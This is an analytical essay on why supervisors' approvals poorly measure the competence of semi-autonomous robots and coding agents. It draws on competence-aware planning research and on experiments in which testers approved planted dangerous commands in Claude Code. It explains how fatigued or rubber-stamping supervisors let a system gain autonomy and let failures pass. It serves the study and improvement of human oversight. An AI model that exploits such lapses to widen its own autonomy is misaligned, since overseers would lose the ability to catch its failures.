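# Human approval as an unreliable signal of a robot's competence

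## Approval, success and competence

A semi-autonomous robot does part of its work alone and depends on a person for the rest. Sidewalk delivery robots and test fleets of driverless cars work this way. The person, or supervisor, may approve a move before the robot makes it, refuse it, take over halfway through, or do nothing. Some robots use these responses as training data to estimate where they can act without help. Collecting this data takes little extra work, since the supervisor has to respond anyway. But an approval records what the supervisor allowed, which may not match what the robot can do.

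### One request at a crosswalk

In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that carries packages across a university campus. The robot can tell whether a crosswalk on its route has no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic. Some crosswalks also have better visibility than others, but the robot's model of the campus doesn't include visibility. It can learn that one light-traffic crosswalk is worse than another only from its supervisor's responses.

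Suppose the robot reaches a crosswalk with light traffic, where its settings require it to either hand over the controls or get permission first. It stops at the kerb and asks to cross. The supervisor judges the gap in traffic big enough and approves, and the robot crosses. Its software then records the situation (this crosswalk, light traffic), the action (cross), the level of autonomy (permission first) and the signal (approval). If the supervisor had approved 17 of the previous 20 such requests, the total is now 18 of 21, and the estimated chance of approval here rises from 85 to about 86 percent.

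The supervisor gives approval before the robot crosses, so the label doesn't describe the crossing itself. Even if a van had to brake hard to let the robot through, the label would still be "approval". A refusal is even less informative, because the robot stays at the kerb and nobody finds out whether the crossing would have worked. The supervisor may have foreseen a collision, or may simply dislike risk.

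Basich and colleagues give their robot four levels of autonomy, which differ in what the person has to do. They also give it four signals, each of which can occur at only one level.

| Level of autonomy | The supervisor's part | Signals the robot can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Carries out the action for the robot | None |
| Prior approval | Answers a query before the robot acts | Approval or refusal |
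| Live supervision | Watches, and can stop the robot or take control | Override or no response |
| No involvement | None | None |

A supervisor has less to go on when approving an action, which requires predicting how it will go, than when overriding one already under way. No response is the hardest signal to interpret. It means the action looked acceptable if the supervisor was watching, but the robot receives the same input if the supervisor was looking at another screen. The cell in the bottom row is empty because a robot that works with no human involvement in some situation gets no responses from the supervisor there. If promoting the robot to that level was a mistake, it can be corrected only if the designers have added some other check.

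### Three quantities that come apart

The word "competence" tends to cover three different things.

The success rate, s, is the probability that the action would succeed in a given situation if nobody interfered. It depends on the robot and the road, not on the supervisor's opinion. The approval rate, a, is the share of requests in that situation to which the supervisor agrees, and the robot can count it. The best level of autonomy is the one with the lowest total penalty when the designer adds up delays, failures and the supervisor's time.

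A robot might cross a certain road safely 99 times in 100 while a nervous supervisor refuses every request. Then s is 0.99, a is zero, and the least-cost level is manual control, because querying only wastes time. Another robot might open a certain door on 70 percent of its attempts, with each failure wasting ten seconds and harming nobody. Its least-cost level is probably no human involvement, even though s is well below that of many crossings that deserve a human check. Basich and colleagues point out that a higher level can bring so many interventions that a lower one has a lower total cost, so the least-cost level need not be the highest one the supervisor permits. Their formal model defines competence as the least-cost level given how the supervisor actually responds, which makes it a property of the robot and supervisor together.

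A robot can find its best level under a particular supervisor without ever estimating s well. Whether that is a fault depends on how people later use the result. If the supervisor changes or leaves, the old level is no longer justified.

### From success to approval

Two further numbers connect s to a. The correct approval rate, h, is the probability that the supervisor approves an action that would succeed. The false approval rate, f, is the probability that the supervisor approves an action that would fail. Approvals come from both kinds of action, so

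a = s·h + (1 − s)·f

The term s·h is the share of all requests that would succeed and get a yes, and (1 − s)·f is the share that would fail and get a yes anyway. The robot observes only the sum of these shares.

If the supervisor approves every action that would succeed and none that would fail, then h = 1 and f = 0, and the formula reduces to a = s. The approval log then accurately measures success. The two rates can also match by chance, when the supervisor refuses exactly as many good actions as they approve bad ones. For example, if 80 of 100 requested actions would succeed, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.4, the supervisor approves 72 of the 80 good actions and 8 of the 20 bad ones. The approval rate is then 80%, the same as the success rate, even though 8 of the approved actions fail and 8 of the refused ones would have succeeded. If all 8 bad approvals occur at the crosswalk with poor visibility,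 the robot will judge its average success rate correctly but misjudge its competence at that crosswalk, where it most needed instruction.

In the rearranged formula a = f + s·(h − f), the supervisor's gap h − f sets how strongly the approval rate responds to the success rate. The table uses invented numbers to compare four supervisors, each overseeing a poor robot (s = 0.5) and a good one (s = 0.9).

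| Supervisor | h | f | a, poor robot | a, good robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Refuses many actions that would succeed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Lets half of the failing actions through | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Approves almost everything unseen | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The over-cautious supervisor makes both robots look worse than they are, but their approval rates stay well apart. The lenient supervisor makes both look better than they are, especially the poor robot. With the supervisor who approves almost everything, the two robots produce the same log, and more data from that supervisor will not distinguish them. An approval rate of 0.75 could come from a robot that succeeds three times in four under a perfect judge, or from one that succeeds half the time under a lenient judge, so nobody can recover the success rate s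 from the approval rate a alone.

The same arithmetic covers live supervision if h is the chance that the supervisor leaves a successful action alone and f is the chance that the supervisor leaves a failing one alone. Then a is the share of actions that nobody interrupted. Operators publish similar figures. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reported that the Korean company Woowa Brothers said its Seoul delivery robots had covered 99.2 percent of their travel distance unassisted after two years of commercial service. That is a real achievement in autonomy, and it shows that people seldom have to step in. It is a looser measure of success, because a stretch that went badly without anyone stepping in counts as unassisted. A tally of operator interventions would also leave out help from passers-by. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes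 99.2 percent of its route alone*, mentions research on online videos of delivery robots in which seven pedestrians pushed a machine that had got stuck.

### Four ways in which supervisors' judgement slips

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms: people overlook problems the system failed to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. A robot that requests permission to cross has in effect recommended crossing, so a biased supervisor is more likely to approve, which raises f. The bias may also raise h a little, but a conscientious supervisor's h is already near 1, so the bias mainly increases approval of failing actions.

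The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so f depends on the working arrangement as much as on the person. A redesigned screen could change the approval rate with no change in the robot. The same report also cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A supervisor's refusal often creates extra work too, because somebody then has to steer the robot across by hand.

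In this literature, complacency means that a supervisor stops checking an automated system closely because their attention has gone elsewhere. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental work and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It does the most harm under live supervision, where a supervisor who misses a failure doesn't override it, and the robot records the lack of an override as a good result. In the formula, f rises while h stays high, because an inattentive person rarely interrupts good actions either. According to Rojas, one operator at the Seoul service now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. That kind of workload can lead to complacency, though no one has reported it there.

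Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove the complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both, so an engineer shouldn't expect to measure them separately in a log of approvals.

Rubber-stamping means approving requests without examining them. The supervisor may have good reasons, such as a long record of harmless requests or a queue of waiting robots. Since the supervisor's answer no longer depends on the action, h and f take the same value, usually close to 1, as in the bottom row of the table above.

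Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they handle more requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core weakness of software agents that seek confirmation before they act, because users grow used to the prompts and start to approve without looking. The evidence concerns software, but the mechanism requires only a person answering a stream of similar questions. Unlike rubber-stamping, fatigue develops over time. f starts low and climbs towards h, so a rises while s stays the same. A robot that assumes its supervisor's scrutiny is constant cannot distinguish this rise in a from an improvement in its own performance.

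This matters for graduated autonomy, a policy the Singapore Consensus itself favours, in which designers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. The Consensus's guidance calls for data on the agent's performance. A designer who uses the approval rate instead, which is much easier to collect, would relax the requirements fastest for the most tired supervisors.

### Missing answers and badly timed questions

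Even a supervisor with h = 1 and f = 0 can leave the robot with a misleading record if some queries go unanswered or the answers come at the wrong time.

The four-signal scheme of Basich and colleagues has no category for a query that nobody answers, since "no response" exists only under live supervision, so a designer has to choose how to treat one. Counting it as a refusal lowers the recorded approval rate. If the supervisor answers 80 percent of queries and approves 90 percent of those, the recorded rate is 72 percent. Discarding it is safe if the missing answers are unrelated to how hard the crossing was, but often they are related. Suppose the robot makes 100 requests in quiet hours, when s is 0.95 and a perfect supervisor answers 90 of them, and 100 in the rush hour, when s is 0.6 and the same supervisor has time for 30. The approval rate among answered requests is about 86 percent,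 while the success rate over all 200 is 77.5 percent. Every answer was right, but the robot becomes overconfident because the hard cases are underrepresented among the answered requests.

Timing can also attach a correct judgement to the wrong situation. A supervisor might approve a crossing because there is a gap in the traffic, but the gap has closed by the time the robot sets off three seconds later. The supervisor judged correctly, but the software records the approval with the traffic conditions at departure. Overrides have the opposite problem of arriving late. A person needs a moment to notice trouble and react, so the software records the stop against whatever the robot is doing by then and treats the move that caused the trouble as acceptable.

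In some situations, a robot has no good time to ask for approval. Basich and colleagues also simulated a car that has to pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before it pulls out, the car may get permission or hand over control. Once it is in the lane, it can't safely stop to wait for a reply, so they remove prior approval as an option and leave manual control and live supervision. From then on, the car can learn only from whether somebody takes the wheel in time.

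## A robot whose competence is defined by its supervisor

In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) expanded their 2020 conference paper into a general planning model, the competence-aware system (CAS). Their running example is again the car that has to pull into the oncoming lane. At every step, a CAS picks both an action and a level of autonomy, and it learns which level to pick from its supervisor's responses. They define competence exactly and prove what the learning converges to, but a robot can satisfy all of their theorems and still fail often.

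### A car behind a parked truck

A car with a person at the wheel is behind a parked truck and can't detect whether anything is coming. The car can stop and wait, edge out for a better view, or go.

The car plans with a domain model that its designers write in advance. The model lists the situations the car may meet, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and the cost of each action. The planner computes the policy that reaches the destination at the lowest expected total cost.

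Two further parts involve the supervisor. The autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy the car may use for each action in each situation. Some of its limits are permanent, such as a legal ban on self-driving in a school zone. Others are provisional, and the supervisor can lift them once the car has some experience. The feedback profile is the car's estimate of how likely this supervisor is to approve, refuse, override or do nothing when the car tries a given action at a given level. The car builds this estimate from logged responses, much as the delivery robot kept its tally of approvals at the crosswalk.

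When the car plans an overtake under live supervision, it assumes that the supervisor will take control with the probability in the feedback profile, and that otherwise the overtake will turn out as the domain model predicts. Experience changes the feedback profile, the autonomy profile and the car's estimate of what happens after a person takes control, but not the domain model, which Basich and colleagues assume the designers have fully specified. So the car accounts for a failure in its planning only if a designer thought of it and gave it a probability and a penalty.

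### Competence as the least-cost level

Formally, the least-cost level is the one the car would choose if it knew exactly how its supervisor responds. For a situation x and a manoeuvre m,

competence(x, m) = the level l that minimises Q(x, m, l; λ)

Here λ is the supervisor's true feedback distribution, the actual probability of each response. Q is the expected total cost of carrying out m at level l and planning as well as possible afterwards. It is the sum of the ordinary cost of driving, the cost of using that level and the cost of the supervisor's time and effort. The success rate s isn't in the formula, so it can affect Q only through the probabilities in the domain model or through the supervisor's overrides, which may or may not track s.

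Basich and colleagues write that the system "is only as competent as the human authority believes it to be", because this competence belongs to the robot and the supervisor together. In their example, a supervisor who understands the car's abilities poorly may leave it with a lower competence than a well-informed supervisor would. They give no example of the reverse, but by the same reasoning, a supervisor who overestimates the car can give it a higher competence than its driving deserves.

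The paper's conclusion describes competence as the best level "consistent with perfect human feedback", but the formal definition requires only perfect knowledge of the feedback, whatever its quality. The two versions agree only if the supervisor judges well.

Basich and colleagues give two main reasons for building the supervisor into the definition. First, the usual alternative defines competence as a success rate above some arbitrary threshold, so a designer would have to choose between, say, 95 and 99 percent. Second, a least-cost rule compares the available options, including asking for help. This is an improvement, but it still relies on arbitrary numbers. Someone has to decide that an override costs ten times as much as a spell of supervision, and in the simulations a threshold on the override rate determines when the car may drive alone.

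The other reason is that people know of hazards the robot can't sense, such as black ice on a sidewalk or an obstacle in dense fog. A supervisor who sees the ice can refuse, and the robot can respect the refusal without knowing the reason for it. I think this is the better of the two arguments in the paper's favour, but it depends on the supervisor seeing more than the robot does. A remote supervisor watching through the robot's camera probably can't see the ice either, and the robot would then count the supervisor's silence in favour of the action.

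Basich and colleagues also compare the robot to an employee, who is competent if they know when to work alone and when to ask for help. But employees usually find out when a job has gone wrong, whereas a CAS updates its estimate of its own competence based only on what its supervisor does.

### What the theorems guarantee

The convergence proof assumes that the supervisor is consistent, meaning that each combination of situation and action has one correct response and the supervisor gives it with at least some fixed probability. The correct response is the one that follows from the supervisor's own way of judging, whether or not it matches the outcome. The proof also assumes that the feedback is stationary, meaning its probabilities don't change over time, that the car encounters every combination of situation and action infinitely often, and that the car can get from its starting level to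 its best level through steps the supervisor would allow.

Under these assumptions, the law of large numbers implies that the observed share of each response approaches its true probability, just as the share of heads approaches one half for a fair coin. Eventually one more response has almost no chance of changing which level appears optimal. The car then stops exploring and uses the optimal level, which is its competence by definition. Basich and colleagues call such a system level-optimal and prove that a CAS becomes level-optimal in the limit.

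They also prove that the car is level-safe, meaning that it never uses a level its supervisor wouldn't allow. The proof is that if the car starts with only permitted levels and adds a level only after the supervisor agrees to it, every level on its list is one the supervisor would allow.

Both results can hold for a car that often fails. Suppose one overtake in ten goes wrong because of ice, which the designers left out of the domain model. The supervisor trusts the car completely, never overrides it and would agree to any level. This supervisor is consistent, and the feedback never changes. The car correctly learns that overrides don't happen, works out that driving with no involvement is optimal, and gets permission to do so. It is now level-optimal and level-safe, although one overtake in ten still goes wrong.

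Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, who designed the CAS, concede part of this. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) states that its convergence result "says nothing about the quality of the CAS's competence", and *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (2021) repeats the point. Both papers, however, are concerned with robots that end up with too little autonomy. For example, a robot might be able to open push doors but not pull doors, and have no record of which doors are which. Its supervisor's approvals would be consistent and correct, but they would look random to the robot, and it would keep asking for help it didn't need.

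Their remedy is to search the robot's unused data for a feature that better predicts the supervisor's responses, and add it to the planning model. They tried this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, which had to get past several doors. It first took the shortest route and needed a person to open a pull door. After adding door type to its model and receiving another refusal, it settled on a longer route with only push doors.

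In that test, the robot learned from approval what it could do because the supervisor knew which doors the robot could open. The refinement method assumes a supervisor who understands the robot well enough to stop any action that would fail, which means f = 0 in the approval formula. Basich and colleagues suggest training and standard feedback criteria as ways to get closer to this, but admit the assumption may not hold in practice.

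### One car, two supervisors

The costs in the journal paper's driving simulations let us work out what happens when f isn't zero. Live supervision costs 1, an override costs another 10, and driving without human involvement costs nothing. Suppose the car would fail in 10 percent of its overtakes. An alert supervisor overrides nine in ten of the overtakes that would fail, and a tired one overrides one in ten. Neither interrupts an overtake that would succeed.

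The alert supervisor's override rate is 0.10 × 0.9, or 9 percent, so the expected cost of live supervision is 1 + 10 × 0.09 = 1.9. The tired supervisor's override rate is 0.10 × 0.1, or 1 percent, and the expected cost is 1 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.1.

| Per 100 supervised overtakes | Alert supervisor | Tired supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakes that would fail if nobody interfered | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides | 9 | 1 |
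| Failures that go ahead | 1 | 9 |
| Expected cost of each overtake, with failures unpriced | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The car is equally good in both columns. With the tired supervisor, nine times as many failures go ahead, but the added cost of supervision appears about 40 percent lower (1.1 instead of 1.9). If the domain model contains no failures, driving alone has an added cost of 0, so the car's planner would favour it under either supervisor. Only the autonomy profile prevents the car from driving alone.

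Adding failures to the domain model helps less than one might expect. Suppose the designers model the 10 percent failure rate correctly and assign each failure a cost of 50. Driving alone then has an expected cost of 0.10 × 50 = 5 per overtake. With the alert supervisor, only one overtake in 100 goes wrong, so the true expected cost of live supervision is 1.9 + 0.01 × 50 = 2.4, which makes it clearly the better choice.

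The car would calculate differently, because in the transition rule Basich and colleagues give for their example, an overtake that nobody overrides fails at the ordinary rate, however good the supervisor is at picking out bad overtakes. The car would therefore score supervision by the alert person at 1.9 + 0.91 × 0.10 × 50 = 6.45 and driving alone at 5, where lower is better, so it would drive alone. The same calculation gives 6.05 for the tired supervisor, so the car would rate the alert supervisor as the worse of the two.

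The rule is accurate if the car can distinguish dangerous overtakes from safe ones, because each kind then counts as a separate situation with its own failure rate. It is inaccurate for hazards that only the supervisor can see, such as the black ice. A designer could give supervised overtakes a lower failure rate, but would first have to find out how many failures this supervisor catches, which the overrides alone don't show.

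### Asking the same person for more autonomy

A CAS needs its supervisor's permission to expand the set of autonomy levels it may use. In a procedure called gated exploration, it considers levels next to the ones already allowed and picks one at random, with less burdensome levels more likely. If that level isn't already allowed, it asks the supervisor, whose approval applies only to that situation and action. In Basich and colleagues' example, a car that may overtake only with a person involved learns that overrides are very unlikely by day, with clear visibility and sparse traffic. It then asks to overtake unsupervised in those conditions.

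The model has a single human authority, so the request goes to the person whose responses prompted it. In 100 overtakes, the tired supervisor has stopped one failure and missed nine. If they didn't notice those nine, they have an honest reason to think the car is reliable and approve the request. The alert supervisor has stopped nine overtakes and would probably refuse. The gate therefore gives the least protection when the override record is most misleading.

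The simulations leave out this conversation. Basich and colleagues let the simulated car add the highest level whenever the likelihood of an override was below 15 percent for navigation through a town, or below 5 percent for overtaking. The car in the worked example fails in one overtake out of ten. With the 5 percent threshold, it would still be supervised if it had the alert supervisor, but would go unsupervised if it had the tired one. With the 15 percent threshold, it would go unsupervised in both cases.

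Level-safety is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. A level counts as allowed if the supervisor would agree to it with any probability above zero, and the car can ask again after a refusal. If a supervisor mistakenly agrees to 2 percent of requests for a level it should refuse, independently each time, the chance of at least one yes in 100 requests is about 87 percent. The proposition still holds after that mistake, because the supervisor did agree.

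Gated exploration never removes a level from the list. The car may still choose a lower level if that looks better, but at the highest level it gets little feedback to learn from. In the journal version, a person in the car can override it at that level too, but nobody has to be watching, and the navigation simulation sets the probability of an override to zero. Permanent limits are a better safeguard, because a tired supervisor can't approve unsupervised overtaking if the designers have ruled it out.

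### Supervisors made of software

Basich and colleagues based the map for their navigation simulation on Amherst, Massachusetts. The car made 100 trips between random points and met pedestrians, other vehicles and blocked views. Its simulated supervisors had fixed rules. For example, they overrode a right turn if the view was blocked and both a pedestrian and another vehicle were present. A supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 followed the rules 80 percent of the time and otherwise picked a response at random.

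The car became level-optimal in every situation it could reach, whether its supervisor's consistency was 0.8, 0.9 or 1. With the least consistent supervisor, it needed about twice as many signals. On one fixed route, fewer than 40 signals brought the car's costs well below those of a car that drove under constant supervision. In the overtaking simulation, convergence took slightly more than 100 signals, all of them overrides.

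These results show that a CAS can quickly learn how a consistent person responds and can save that person work, but not that it learns where it succeeds. Every manoeuvre at the simulated intersections succeeds, because the designers built the simulation that way. The supervisor still overrides a left turn if the view is blocked and a pedestrian is present, so the car's competence there is manual control, the lowest level available. The experiment counts that level as correct even though the car's success rate is 100 percent.

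Further simulations tested the method for adding missing features. A supervisor called "Cautious" took over in snow at night, though the weather had no effect on the simulated car. Another, "Conscientious", took over when the car was holding up traffic behind it. Basich and colleagues explain that a vehicle waiting behind puts social pressure on the person in the car without making the manoeuvre less safe. With the missing features added, the car reached or nearly reached full level-optimality in the situations it visited. It had learned what made each supervisor uneasy, as the definition of competence requires.

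The random errors in these simulations were also milder than a tired person's. No simulated supervisor came close to being as uninformative as the tired one in the worked example, who has h = 1 and f = 0.9, a gap of only 0.1. Under live supervision there are two possible responses, so a simulated supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 leaves an acceptable action alone 90 percent of the time and an unacceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the rules matched real success and failure, h would be 0.9 and f would be 0.1, a gap of 0.8.

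### Overrides by two real drivers

Basich and colleagues also had data from two human safety drivers, who sat in a prototype autonomous vehicle and overrode it by braking or accelerating. For each driver, the researchers calculated how strongly three override signals correlated with 11 features in the car's planning model.

The two drivers agreed on some features and differed on others. One feature correlated at about 0.38 with the same signal for both drivers. Another had a correlation of 0.27 for the first driver and −0.20 for the second, so the first driver overrode more often in circumstances where the second did so less often. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone. They also state that no correlation was stronger than 0.4, although their figures for the second driver include −0.41 and −0.55. Most of the correlations are much weaker, so the listed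 features still account for only a small part of what the drivers did.

If these differences persist, the same car could have a different competence with each driver. That makes sense for deciding how to share the driving with each of them, but it would be strange for a measure of the car's own ability, which doesn't change with the driver. The analysis is preliminary, and some of the difference may come from the roads each person drove. The correlations also can't show which overrides prevented a failure, so they can't be used to determine which driver had better judgment.

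### Errors that come late

Basich and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may not be stationary. They argue that a new supervisor may misjudge the car at first but will learn its abilities by watching it, so the feedback should settle as long as those abilities stay fixed. The early errors then lose their influence, and the car still converges to its competence. They suggest a training phase and standard feedback criteria to speed this up. They also simulated a supervisor whose consistency began at 0.6 and rose by 0.1 after each trip. The car converged about as fast as with supervisors whose consistency was 0.9 or 1 throughout, which isn't surprising, since this supervisor was perfectly consistent from the fifth trip on.

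That reply works for supervisors who improve. For supervisors who grow less attentive, the same averaging dilutes the early, accurate responses. Suppose the car keeps a simple tally of overrides, and its supervisor is alert for the first 100 overtakes and tired from then on. The supervisor overrides the car nine times in the first 100 overtakes and once in the next 100, so the recorded rate falls from 9 to 5 percent. One more overtake without an override takes the rate below the threshold in the overtaking simulation, even though the car still fails as often as it did at the start.

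With more data, the recorded rate keeps falling towards 1 percent. The feedback has settled, as the reply requires, but at the tired supervisor's rate. Giving recent responses more weight would help the car discount a beginner's mistakes, but it would also make the car discount the alert period sooner.

Supervisors probably learn the car's limits in the first days, then pay less attention over the following months. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York says drivers find it very challenging to stay attentive while in charge of an automated vehicle. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice didn't remove complacency, which also suggests that experience alone won't make supervisors' feedback reliable.

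Basich and colleagues note that a person may tire after repeatedly taking manual control. In the CAS model, this fatigue raises the cost of the person's help but doesn't make their responses less accurate. The chance of an override can, however, depend on the previous level of autonomy. They suggest that overrides may become rarer after a spell of supervision because the person understands better what the car is doing, but wandering attention would produce the same drop.

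Other planning models share this gap. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, argue that existing models don't adequately represent how the value of human involvement depends on the person's engagement. In their framework, the robot accounts for engagement when it plans, so when a person's engagement declines, the robot may wait, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone. Going ahead alone is sensible only if the robot has a sound estimate of its success rate, and a CAS with an inattentive supervisor can't get one from the feedback.

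Other work relaxes the assumption of a single, unchanging supervisor. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (Basich, 2023) extends the CAS to several supervisors whose states change, and *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) treats fatigue and skill as hidden states the system must infer. *Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a robot trained to predict its own failures, so that its estimate of competence no longer depends on a supervisor's approval.

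## People approving a software agent's commands

This case involves a coding agent instead of a robot, and it directly measures the false approval rate, f, which is how often people approve actions that would fail. Measuring f requires requests that are certain to be bad, and sending a robot into traffic to produce them would be irresponsible. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. An experimenter can put a destructive command into such a request, record the answer, and never run the command.

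A "good" action here means a safe one. A safe command may still achieve nothing useful, so h and f here describe how well people spot danger, which is only part of judging an agent's competence.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, and the other 910 approved it, so f = 0.864.

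With a sample this large, chance alone would move the refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the rate is an average across people. It could mean that one tester in seven read every prompt, or that every tester read about one prompt in seven. The difference matters for a robot with one supervisor, because in the first case a few supervisors would be excellent and the rest would be useless.

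The danger was detectable. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, a feature in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89 percent). The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so people added little even where the automatic check failed.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't harder to recognise. However, the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't state whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

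Fatigue also can't be the main explanation. Testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early on, before they had much time to tire, and long sessions raised that rate by only 12 percentage points. Most of the false approvals must have other causes, such as habits people brought with them, prompts they couldn't interpret, or having no reason to care.

### What one approval is worth

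To work out how much we can learn from an approval, we also need h, the rate at which people approve safe commands. Anthropic doesn't report h for the testers, but it does report that users in ordinary work approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate covers both safe and unsafe commands, and it comes from different people in a different setting. Still, most real prompts are probably for harmless commands, so we can use 97 percent as an illustrative value of h.

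Suppose we already believe that 95 percent of an agent's commands are safe. Out of 10,000 commands, 9,500 are safe and users approve 9,215 of them. The other 500 are dangerous and users approve 432. An approved command is therefore safe with probability

0.95·h / (0.95·h + 0.05·f) = 9,215 / (9,215 + 432) ≈ 95.5 percent

The approval raises our confidence by half a percentage point. With f = 0.95, the rate after 50 prompts, users approve 475 of the dangerous commands, and the answer is 95.1 percent.

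The borrowed figure makes little difference. Even if users approved every safe command (h = 1), one approval from the average tester would raise the probability only to 95.7 percent. The gap h − f is about 0.11, close to the gap in the invented numbers for the tired supervisor in the driving example.

In a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants with no professional software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant attempted. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1 percent of the required actions and 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones (96 of 238).

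The table puts these rates through the same calculation, along with an invented attentive supervisor. For Yan's participants, "safe" means within the assigned task.

| Supervisor | h | f | Belief that the action is safe, after approval | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 0.97 (borrowed) | 0.864 | 95.5% | 80.7% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 0.97 (borrowed) | 0.95 | 95.1% | 91.9% |
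| Yan's participants, deciding on every action | 0.941 | 0.403 | 97.8% | 65.3% |
| Attentive supervisor (invented) | 0.97 | 0.10 | 99.5% | 38.8% |

In every row, a refusal changes the estimate more than an approval does. But the exact values in the refusal column are unreliable, because they are much more sensitive to h and because people also refuse safe commands when they want something done differently.

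Even independent approvals of the same command add up slowly. Raising confidence in the command from 95 to 99 percent would take 15 such approvals from average testers, or 80 from testers who had already seen 50 prompts. Repeated approvals from one person aren't independent. Someone who clicks "allow" out of habit will do it again, so their fifteenth approval adds almost no evidence.

The effect on an approval log is just as bad. At the average tester's rates, an agent whose commands are safe 95 percent of the time would have 96.5 percent of them approved, and an agent whose commands are dangerous half the time would have 91.7 percent approved. After 50 prompts, the dangerous agent's approval rate would be 96.0 percent, close to the 96.5 percent the safer agent gets from the average tester.

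In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when a deadline was close. Salerno and colleagues warn designers of adaptive permission systems that repeated clicks on "allow" don't by themselves show that the user wants the same decision in future.

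### Commands and plans

Users reject Claude Code's plans of proposed steps 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for individual permission prompts.

Neither number measures users' attention. If 97 percent of commands were safe, a perfect supervisor would approve exactly 97 percent of them. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93 percent, and the rise since then could mean that the agent has improved or that users have stopped checking its commands. Users may reject plans more often than commands because plans are more often wrong, or because rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for changes. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but no bad plans, so there is no value of f for plans to compare with the 0.864 for commands.

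Still, some evidence suggests that people judge an agent's plan better than its individual commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65 percent selected a misunderstood task or wrong direction, 54 percent a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34 percent a risky or destructive command. A plan in plain language shows the user whether the agent has understood the task, which a permission prompt usually doesn't.

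The wording of prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. One example it gives is a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A user could read the whole prompt and still approve something destructive. In Yan's experiment, where the prompts described each action in plain language, people did distinguish between actions. Of the 34 who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport unasked, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

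Care taken in one kind of review doesn't seem to carry over to another. Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67 percent of other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes, were more careful about four of the seven types of action, though.

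Asking people for approval less often seems an obvious remedy. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules confirmation points during a long task by weighing the time a person spends checking against the time lost if an early error spoils everything after it. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54 percent less time. These results do not show how many bad steps people approved.

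In Yan's study, a second group of participants set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions that still reached them. That rate is partly a selection effect, since anyone who objected strongly could have chosen "never" and wouldn't have seen the prompt. But the group also blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach overall than the people who decided on every action. The rule-setting group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the moment participants were least inclined to refuse.

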